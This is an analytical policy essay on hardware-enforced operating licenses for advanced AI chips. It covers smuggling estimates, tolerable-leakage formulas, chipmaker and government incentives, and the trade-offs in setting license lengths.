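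The most recent and largest estimate is from Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026). In *No Red Flags*, they put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power draw, and found at least $11 billion of such trade in public statistics for 2026. If all the chips were H100s, which each draw about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million chips. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the capacity could be higher. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, and trade figures for servers also include ordinary machines. Still, every source shows the same trend, and smuggling had probably not slowed by the end of 2026.

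All of these chips got past border controls, paperwork and the occasional inspection. None of them had to get past a license check of its own, so the estimates can't show how well one would work. Under a governance license, leakage would depend on two rates:

leakage = share of chips diverted × share of diverted chips that run without permission

If smugglers divert 10% of exports and the license check stops 80% of those chips, leakage is 2% of exports. Smuggling estimates help a regulator gauge the diversion rate, but not the share of diverted chips a license check would stop. They also indicate how strong demand is. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers willing to pay that premium to evade the present controls might also pay to defeat a license check.

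### A tolerance that shrinks as exports grow

Suppose a government wants to keep an adversary's computing capacity below some limit T. The adversary already has capacity S, and exporters ship N chips under license. If all the leaked chips go to this adversary, and everything is in H100-equivalents, the leakage the license can bear is

tolerable share = (T − S) ÷ N

With a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the formula gives these results:

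| Adversary already has (S) | Licensed exports (N) | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 3% |
| 40,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | any number | none |

If exports double while a regulator holds leakage at 6%, 120,000 chips will get through, which is 60,000 over the limit. To stay at the limit, the regulator has to halve the leakage rate to 3%. A software vendor may want a lower rate of unlicensed use, but sales growth doesn't require one. If its market doubles and the share of unlicensed users stays the same, it has twice as many unlicensed users and twice as many paying ones, and its profit roughly doubles.

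The formula is easy to misuse in two ways. If only half of the leaked chips reach the adversary in question, the tolerable share doubles, so a single worldwide leakage rate is not enough to judge a license. The adversary's existing capacity, S, also includes every chip it got before the license existed. CNAS estimated that secure chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari cites a figure of another four years for them to become widespread. Chips diverted in the meantime would run without any license check and would all count toward S.

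For China, S is already large. If Epoch AI's figures are right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, none of which need an operating license to run. If T is lower than that, no future license can keep China below it, and the tolerable leakage will be zero until enough of the old chips wear out or become obsolete.

### Slowing a rival, denying a cluster, verifying a treaty

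If the aim is to slow a rival, the license fails gradually rather than at a particular number of chips. Each leaked chip makes the rival slightly faster, much as each lost buyer makes a vendor slightly poorer. A country that gets a third of its computing capacity from smugglers has 1.5 times what it would otherwise have. Ansari cites a finding that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If the rival's total capacity grew at that pace, smuggling would put it about three and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise be. At the top of Epoch AI's range, where more than half of China's capacity is smuggled, the lead would be more than six months.

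Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a government values a few months. CNAS judged that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the US controls, even though its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up only 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. A license that halved the smuggled capacity would still be worth having for this purpose, even if the remaining leakage was high enough to embarrass a regulator.

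A stricter goal is to deny an adversary any cluster large enough to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The tolerance formula applies directly to this goal. Leaked chips do little harm until the adversary has enough for such a cluster, at which point the policy has failed. Average past leakage is therefore a poor guide. If the adversary could gain 1 million more H100-equivalents before reaching that limit, leakage at Epoch AI's median of 660,000 would be acceptable but leakage at its upper figure of 1.6 million would not, so a cautious regulator would have to plan for the upper figure.

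A governance license can also tolerate some leakage if the leaked chips are scattered, because a few dozen chips in each of a thousand companies won't train a frontier model. Epoch AI's sources describe some orders of hundreds or thousands of chips, but many gray-market sellers had only dozens. The license can tolerate less leakage to a state, which can order companies to hand over their chips. Newer training methods are also reducing the tolerable amount, because they need much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across several continents. Those models are small by current standards, and it's unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

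For a treaty, not knowing how much has leaked can be as damaging as the leak itself. Suppose two states agree that each will run no more than 1 million H100-equivalents, and each believes that a hidden stock of 200,000 would give the other a dangerous advantage. An inspector has to be confident that any hidden stock is smaller than 200,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 million wide. With that much uncertainty, the inspector couldn't certify compliance even if both states were complying.

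Treaties have an advantage over smuggling controls because the parties have agreed to admit inspectors. Ansari therefore argues that chips under a treaty need to be tamper-evident more than tamper-proof, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If a state breaks the license check on its own chips and inspectors find out within weeks, the other party can respond before the state gains much from the extra computing capacity, so a treaty could tolerate a fair number of failures that are detected quickly, but very few that stay hidden. However, Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing, like most of the mechanisms a treaty would rely on, as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

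### The case for an imperfect license

Several analysts who favor stronger controls on chips don't expect them to prevent all leakage. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise said that preventing smuggling completely "would be impossible", and that enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. Location checks would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, though nobody can know how many smugglers the expense would deter.

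This is a sensible aim for export enforcement and fits the goal of slowing a rival, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a fixed limit on capacity. Breaking up a ring that would have smuggled 50,000 chips is a success by CSET's standard, but whether it keeps an adversary below the limit depends on how many other rings there are. Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg, with perhaps 50% or perhaps 90% of it hidden.

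Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come closer to defending a leaky governance license. They propose that chips periodically obtain a cryptographic signature to keep working, and that a chip shut itself down if its license expires or someone moves it without authorization. These features are meant to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, alongside export controls, inspections and other defenses that each catch some of what the others miss. They say outright that the features are not meant to be perfectly secure.

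Targeting the expected number of leaked chips that work makes sense if each does about the same harm, but it can mislead when the goal is to keep an adversary's capacity under a limit. Suppose 100,000 chips are diverted and a regulator can choose between two license checks. The first fails on 5% of the chips, so 5,000 of them run. The second works on every chip unless somebody discovers an attack that defeats it on all of them, which has a 5% chance of happening. The expected number of working chips is 5,000 in both cases. If the adversary can add 60,000 chips before reaching the limit, it never exceeds the limit under the first check but has a 5% chance of doing so under the second. If it can add only 3,000, it always exceeds the limit under the first check but still has only a 5% chance under the second, which is then much the better choice. A regulator has to know the limit before choosing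 between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want chip controls mainly to keep AI capabilities from a different opponent, "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A rogue actor starts with almost no chips and has less money than a superpower. CNAS cites an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, and at that price 50,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion. A terrorist group couldn't pay this, whether or not the chips required a license, and a small state might struggle to. Worldwide leakage of 3% could be harmless for this purpose if nearly all of it went to Chinese technology companies.

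A terrorist group could run or adapt a model that somebody else has trained, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Ansari cites work showing that models well below the usual training thresholds can pose serious risks, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would disrupt much ordinary research and business. If a group needs only 100 chips, no plausible leakage rate would be low enough to keep it from getting them.

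### Ways around a limit on capacity

A skeptic can object that the limit would fail anyway, because an adversary can rent computing abroad, build its own chips, or learn to do more with fewer.

Renting is the most immediate of these. Epoch AI's estimate counts only hardware that physically entered China. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Renting from data centers in Southeast Asia was generally legal until recently, so long as no company headquartered in China owned the chips. A governance license that checked only the chip and its owner would not prevent this, because the chip would be at its declared address with a valid license file while running a Chinese company's work.

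According to BIS (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on shipments by renting computing from data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

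Like T in the formula, this limit stays the same whatever the size of the data center. But it applies to a single site or a group of linked sites, not to everything a country rents. A hundred unconnected data centers could each provide slightly less than the limit and together supply the equivalent of about 75,000 H100s. The rule also concerns exports, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

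Domestic chips add to S without passing through any control. According to CNAS, Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by early 2025, so the alternative was still weak. That may change, partly depending on how strict the license is. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. A software vendor whose strict license check drives people to a free alternative loses some customers, but a government that drives its adversary to domestic chips could lose the whole basis for its license, which works only while the adversary wants chips that the government can influence.

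Better algorithms lower T if the limit is meant to deny a particular capability. Each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less computing. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or adapt an existing model with what Ansari says is typically less than 1% of the computing used to train it. Suppose the computing needed for a dangerous capability halves every year. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents then falls to 50,000 after one year. If an adversary already has 40,000, the number that can leak without exceeding the limit falls from 60,000 to 10,000, and tolerable leakage on a million exports drops from 6% to 1%. After about 16 months the limit falls to the 40,000 the adversary already has, so no leakage is tolerable even if no chips have leaked.

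If the purpose is instead to keep a rival behind the frontier, T can rise, because the frontier takes more computing every year. The same stock of leaked chips therefore matters less over time. Arguments that "thresholds erode" are often about denying a capability, and it's a mistake to apply them unchanged to a race between two states.

### Buying time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, assumes that controls will erode. In its framework, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and shared know-how usually make it cheaper each year for others to match, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Even if the policy doesn't change, the gap widens between the number of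 actors who want the capability and the number the authorities will tolerate, and the burden of enforcement may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain.

In this framework, export controls and similar tools raise the cost of acquisition, which affects actors who were close to finding it worthwhile. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce, the cost halves every year, and a group would pay up to $10 million. The group will be able to afford it in about 3.3 years. If a governance license doubles the cost of getting enough chips, and chips are nearly the whole cost, the wait becomes about 4.3 years. Doubling the cost always adds one halving period, whatever the starting price, so if costs halve every six months, the same license adds only six months.

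In Sytsma's account, a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Protection lasts longer if the cost of enforcement rises slowly as the number of actors to monitor grows. A governance license partly fits that description, since signing another million license files costs very little. But Petrie's version also depends on inspectors visiting declared addresses and officials scrutinizing applicants, and that work grows with the number of owners.

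The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Sytsma recommends using it to build defenses around the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models become common. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe nonproliferation as a way to give policymakers time to make society more resilient, rather than as a permanent solution. On this view, a governance license could leak from its first day and still be worthwhile, as long as it leaked slowly enough for the defenses to be ready first.

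## Who loses money when a license is evaded, and who runs the check

A software vendor that tolerates 20 unlicensed machines at an engineering firm bears the loss itself, because it earns nothing from them. But a chipmaker has usually collected the full price of a chip that ends up with a smuggler. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell companies then disappear. The sale looks ordinary to the chipmaker. Smugglers keep the markup, which Epoch AI thinks may double the price, and the security harm falls on people who had no part in the deal.

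### What a strict check does to a chipmaker's profit

The vendor's formula started with a gain, the unlicensed users who would buy once a stricter check stopped them. For a chipmaker this term is a loss. The smuggler is already a paying customer, and would stop buying chips that didn't run:

gain to the chipmaker = penalties and lost exports avoided − profit on diverted sales lost − profit on lawful sales lost − cost of the check

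In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker exports a million chips a year at a profit of $20,000 each, and smugglers divert 5% of them. A strict license check would deter the buyers of 40,000 of those 50,000 chips, and the chipmaker could sell half of the 40,000 to someone else. The check would also drive away 1% of lawful customers, who don't want a foreign government to influence whether their chips run.

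| Item | Calculation | Effect on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted sales lost | 20,000 × $20,000 | −$400 million |
| Lawful sales lost | 9,500 × $20,000 | −$190 million |
| Cost of the check | | −$50 million |
| Total before penalties avoided | | −$640 million |

This sum leaves out the harm that diverted chips do. A chipmaker that decides how strict a governance license is may therefore make it too lax, even if nobody at the company wants its chips smuggled. The temptation to be lax is weaker during a shortage. If the chipmaker could sell all 40,000 chips to other buyers, it would not lose the $400 million.

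### Penalties, reputation and the risk of losing exports

Criminal penalties have fallen mainly on smugglers. A congressional letter from Rep. Gabe Amo's office cites a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the Justice Department shut it down. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to swap labels. A chipmaker's liability depends largely on what it knew. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. A standard based on knowledge gives a company little reason to investigate its customers closely, although US export rules count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

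Reputation has had a more visible effect. In 2025, according to Transformer, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smuggling was happening. Between those statements, a scandal broke over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating for smuggling. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion. Huang resigned in November, the board reinstated him 11 days later, and within another week Nvidia had announced stricter controls. So public pressure can change a chipmaker's behavior, but in this case it took a scandal about the chief executive's private life, long after hundreds of thousands of chips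 had reached China.

The threat of losing exports is potentially much stronger. All exports in the illustration earn $20 billion a year, so the $640 million check would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of losing a year's exports by 3.2 percentage points. Nvidia has reason to take that threat seriously:

- Senators of both parties have asked the Commerce Department to suspend its export licenses for AI chips to China and to intermediaries, according to 3DTested.
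- The November rule on remote access requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports.
- On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

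But the last two measures apply to whole countries or generations of chips, whichever company made them. A chipmaker that built a good license check would share the benefit with rivals that built none, and could still lose its exports because their chips leaked. Nvidia, as the market leader, has more to lose from such a ban than a small rival, so it has more reason to act. Overall, the argument holds in a weaker form. Chipmakers have some incentive to prevent diversion, but it depends more on political attention than on how much harm the diverted chips do.

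### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association, whose members include Nvidia, said it also strongly opposed diversion, but warned that complex and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. In an earlier letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with the industry and with NIST, the US standards agency, before writing new requirements.

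In private, Nvidia seems to have taken a different view of feasibility. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement its tracking measures. Newsroom America's report on the interview quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster supports the bill, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, his account fits other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100s.

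That largely settles whether a location check can work, at least on Nvidia's chips, but not whether one would work reliably across millions of chips, which the trade associations want to establish first. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. A trial on one group of exported chips would address much of the objection. A license that halts chips would need more testing than a location check, because a fault would stop lawful work.

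The direct cost of location checks looks modest. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The researchers behind these estimates favor the idea, and the figures don't cover hardware built to resist a state adversary. Delay may cost more than the checks themselves. The reseller International Computer Concepts told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule.

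Losing foreign customers' trust is harder to price and could cost much more. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a mandate would make the US government appear to control American AI technology. Customers might then turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. They would have more reason to worry about a governance license than about tracking, because a US regulator could refuse to renew the license during a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave, but if the license check in the illustration drove away 5% of lawful customers instead of 1%, the lost profit would rise from $190 million to $950 million.

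### Nvidia on kill switches, and its own tracking software

The security objection bears most directly on a governance license. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in mechanism for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who gained control of that mechanism could turn off the Nvidia processors in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and supercomputers.

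The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access damaged users' trust.

Unlike the Clipper Chip, Petrie's license gives nobody access to the owner's data, and the regulator can't order a running chip to stop. But every licensed chip would eventually halt if the regulator stopped signing licenses, so the design has the single point of failure that Nvidia warns about. Limiting the license to data-center chips would protect most scanners and radar systems, but not hospitals or companies that rent computing from those data centers.

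In its post, Nvidia accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. A governance license can't meet that condition, because a license check that the owner can turn off won't stop an owner who wants to evade it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether any public authority should have this power over a chip someone else has bought, and better engineering can't resolve that.

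Nvidia's approach to tracking, however, has changed considerably in a year. In December 2025 it presented the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for monitoring the health of data-center chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

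Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 22 million H100s. Nvidia also decides who must use Fleet Intelligence and what happens to a customer who doesn't. The company has adopted the measure that lets it learn about diversion but rejected the one that would make diverted chips useless, as we would expect from its incentives.

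### The government earns money from sales too

Handing the decision to a government doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Since January 2026 the United States has allowed sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, to Chinese customers case by case, subject to a 25% charge. Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that exporters must also certify that the shipments won't create a shortage in the US market. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, the charge would bring in $750 million, more than 60 times the estimated cost of the Chip Security Act's extra staff.

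The charge gives the government conflicting incentives. The government collects nothing on a smuggled chip, so it loses revenue from diversion much as a software vendor does from piracy, and this gives it a reason to want a strict license check. But it also earns more by approving more buyers. A governance license could therefore work as designed, with very little leakage, while the authority behind it approved so many chips that the adversary passed the limit anyway. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 approved H200s would use up the whole limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier illustration, even without smuggling.

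Revenue is unlikely to be the main motive. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted toward protecting US chip firms' market share. There is also a security argument for this, since legal sales reduce demand for smuggled chips and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The administration has been both strict and lenient. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that it approved very large sales to Chinese companies, while the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms. Mollman and Feldman report that President Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

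Members of Congress have noticed both problems. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the chairman asks whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accuses Huang of putting profit before security and asks why the government let him.

### Dividing the work

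Petrie addresses the chipmaker's conflict of interest by having a regulator decide on each license and sign it, while the manufacturer only distributes the files. The manufacturer is well placed to distribute them because it already sends firmware updates to its customers, and it can't extend a favored customer's allowance without the regulator's signature. But it still writes the firmware that verifies the signature, so a careless or reluctant company could follow all the regulator's decisions and still ship a license check that is easy to defeat.

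Outside testing addresses that weakness. Independent engineers would try to break the license check before the chips went on sale, and the regulator would approve only designs that passed. The industry may object less to this than to a mandate, because the trade associations want NIST involved and Nvidia called for "independent validation" in its post. The regulator should choose the testers, or at least approve them, because a laboratory that depends on a chipmaker for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

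Requiring signatures from several authorities would deal with the government's conflict of interest. The chip could hold three public keys and accept a license only if two of the three authorities had signed it. No single authority could then approve a buyer alone or shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and a thief would need two keys. If each authority wrongly approved 10% of bad applications, independently of the others, only 2.8% of bad applications would get the two signatures they needed. But three offices under the same president would probably respond to the same pressure, which would bring the figure closer to 10%. An authority in an allied country would be more independent and might reassure foreign customers, although the US government would have to give up some control.

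CNAS proposed changing chipmakers' incentives directly by rewarding secure designs with export access. A company whose chips had a strong enough license check could sell them where the government would otherwise refuse or restrict exports. In the illustration, permission to sell another 32,000 chips a year would cover the $640 million cost. The reward would also go to the company that did the work, whereas every chipmaker benefits when the government decides against a ban. Martin found some evidence that this could work. The vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

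The reward has two drawbacks. It encourages chipmakers to build the cheapest design that passes the tests, so the reward can be no better than the tests. It also increases exports, and the share of chips that can safely leak falls as exports grow.

Congress may soon have to consider these arrangements seriously. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covered only tracking. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips.

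## How long a product may run between checks

A law requiring a license to operate AI chips, like the one Foster intends to propose, would have to set how long each license lasts. Commercial vendors often choose long terms and add a grace period, because most customers whose licenses lapse have done nothing dishonest. The engineering firm's purchasing department may take three weeks to approve a renewal. A new firewall may cut the program off from the vendor's server, and a ship or a mine may have no connection.

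Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $10,000 a year. When their licenses come up for renewal, 50 pay late and five don't intend to pay. A 30-day grace period gives those five about $4,000 of free use in total. Without it, the vendor would also lock out the 50 late payers, and losing even one of them to a rival would cost the vendor $10,000 a year.

These numbers are invented, but vendors' support pages describe the same kind of trouble. Broadcom's *License shows expired status despite valid subscription* describes how paying customers of VMware, its data center software business, can still see a red banner about expired licenses because a usage report is overdue. Such pages show that honest customers miss deadlines, though they are a biased sample because people who cheat don't ask for help.

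Vendors' own documents give these periods:

- According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that fails to get a license for its share of a graphics chip runs at full capability for 20 minutes and then slows down, and after 24 hours general computing on the chip stops working.
- If a licensed virtual machine shuts down improperly, its license stays checked out for seven days before other machines can use it, according to Nvidia (2025).
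- VMware requires customers with disconnected sites to upload a usage file and install a new license file within every 180 days, failing which their existing workloads keep running but they can't manage them centrally or create new ones.
- VMware's management program, vCenter 9.0, comes with a 60-day evaluation license, after which it disconnects the computers it manages, as Broadcom's *Unable to install VCF Operations 9.0 due to expired vCenter License* explains.

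The 180-day limit is much shorter than many VMware contracts. Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* gives the example of a contract valid until 2028 whose license appears to expire in 2026. The vendor sells several years of use but makes the customer renew the license file twice a year. A regulator could likewise approve an owner for three years but issue licenses for a week at a time. How long each license lasts would then matter more than how long the approval lasts, because the chip checks only the license file.

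### What an adversary can do with the remaining time

A vendor that allows too much time between checks loses some fees. Under a governance license, that time lets an adversary keep computing after the regulator has decided to stop it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The regulator therefore has to refuse the next license and wait for the current one to run out.

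If owners renew their chips' licenses on different days, some chips will have nearly a full term left when the regulator refuses and others almost nothing. On average they have half a term. They can also use any spare licenses in storage, and then the grace period:

chip-days left = number of chips × (half a license term + stored spare licenses + grace period)

All times are in days, and a chip-day is one chip running for one day. The table applies the formula to 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

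| | Long terms | Short terms |
|---|---|---|
| License term | 30 days | 7 days |
| Spare licenses | one, for 30 days | none |
| Grace period | 14 days | 1 day |
| Average time left per chip | 59 days | 4.5 days |
| Chip-days left | 5.9 million | 450,000 |
| Operations left | about 2 × 10^26 | about 1.6 × 10^25 |

With long terms, an adversary has time for 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold above which a since-revoked US executive order required developers to report a training run. Even with short terms, the adversary can exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The average time left would have to be under 2.9 days to keep the total below 10^25.

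These totals are somewhat too high for a single model, because the chips don't all stop at once. With long terms, the full cluster runs for at least 44 days, enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. With short terms, it runs for only one day, enough for 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The adversary could continue with fewer chips, but the cluster would shrink every day for a week.

The totals are too low for an adversary that can choose when to break the rules. If it could renew every license the day before, each chip would have 74 days left under long terms or eight under short ones. A regulator can prevent this by keeping renewal dates spread out and refusing early renewals.

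Most of this computing is within the license terms, so only the part done during the grace period counts as leakage. Without a grace period, the long-term scheme would have no leakage in this example, but the adversary would still get about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The formula also counts only the time after the regulator withdraws permission. If inspectors take 90 days to notice that chips are missing, the chips run for an average of 149 days under long terms and 94.5 under short ones. The shorter terms cut the adversary's total time by 37%, compared with 92% if the regulator knew at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on a report of the chip's location or activity. Each renewal would then also be a check, so shorter terms would help the regulator discover missing chips sooner.

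Whether 30-day terms are too long depends on the purpose of the license. If a chip is useful for four years, a smuggled one that stops after 59 days has worked for about 4% of its useful life. Few buyers would pay double the normal price for that, so even long terms could ruin a smuggling business if the regulator noticed the diversion quickly. But long terms would do little to stop a state that wanted to finish one large training run.

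### Why licenses can't be very short

If each license lasts 30 days, 100,000 chips need about 1.2 million licenses a year. They need 5.2 million if licenses last seven days, and 36.5 million if they last one day. Computers can easily sign that many, but more renewals mean more chances of failure. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, weekly licenses would halt about 1.4 chips a day, and daily licenses would halt ten.

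That is a small share of the chips, but a training run can involve thousands of them working in step, and one that drops out can interrupt the rest. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, similarly point out that false alerts from security features can be rare on each chip and still cause trouble in a large cluster. The paper leaves open how much computing each license should allow.

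Petrie's 2025 design needs far more licenses than the firmware version of 2024. It places thousands of small security circuits around each chip, and each circuit blocks part of the chip's work unless it has its own recent license. One calculation in the paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day, which comes to 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to handle the whole exchange, and the owner would need a dependable way to relay the messages.

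Frequent renewal is even harder in isolated data centers. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading AI developers want to air-gap their systems (disconnect them from outside networks) to protect them from attack. Licenses can still reach these sites, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for delivering them on physical media and having people handle the renewal requests.

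In the 2024 firmware design, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip IDs and carries the license files in. In the 2025 design, each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a license made for that number, so someone has to carry the numbers out and then bring the licenses back. Petrie suggests that these licenses last for days, so that owners have time to restore a failed connection, with satellite links or a courier as a backup.

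A weekly courier is a reasonable burden for a data center with 100,000 chips, which would cost billions of dollars. It would be harder on a small research site, whose operators might ask for VMware's 180 days. But if the large data center also got 180 days, its chips would have an average of 90 days left to run, even without spares or a grace period. That is enough time for about 3 × 10^26 operations.

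On chips already in use, the number of fuses that record used licenses may limit how short each license can be. 100 fuses last five years only if each license covers about 18 days, and weekly licenses would need 261. With 18-day licenses, no spares and no grace period, 100,000 chips would have 900,000 chip-days left on their licenses, twice as many as under the short terms in the table.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. A chip that restarted once a month would use two 18-day licenses between restarts, or 120 in five years, so its 100 fuses would run out before the five years were up. Manufacturers can fix this in new chips. Petrie estimates that 2,000 one-time bits in a security circuit would be enough for five years of daily licenses. The main version of the 2025 design keeps no record, because a license for an old random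 number is useless.

Short license terms can weaken security. In one variant of the 2025 design, meant as a backup in case someone breaks the cryptography, each circuit shares a 10,000-bit secret with the regulator, and every license reveals 50 of those bits. About 100 licenses over five years would expose at most half of the secret. Daily licenses would expose nearly all of it, and an attacker who had kept the old licenses could then forge new ones. Petrie therefore proposes monthly licenses for these circuits.

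### Stored licenses and unused allowances

A spare license adds more to an adversary's time than the current one does, because the current license is on average half used when the regulator withdraws permission, while the spare is unused. In the long-term case, the spare accounts for 30 of the 59 days. Honest owners want spares so they can keep working when a renewal is late, which is also why vendors' customers want grace periods.

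To prevent owners from stockpiling licenses, Petrie recommended proof of use. This proof is an attestation, a statement that the chip signs with its own private key. Suppose the regulator has issued a chip licenses 1 to 12, and the chip attests that number 10 is the latest it has accepted. The owner still has licenses 11 and 12 left to use, so a regulator that allows only one spare would refuse to issue number 13.

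The proof depends on the chip's key staying secret. An owner who extracted the key could sign false statements and collect licenses without using them. In discussing location checks, which also depend on such keys, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it's unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack to extract one.

Stockpiling is harder under Petrie's 2025 design, because each license must match a number that a circuit has just generated, and the allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. But each valid license adds to the allowance while the chip is on, so the regulator would still have to refuse an owner who requested ten licenses in one afternoon.

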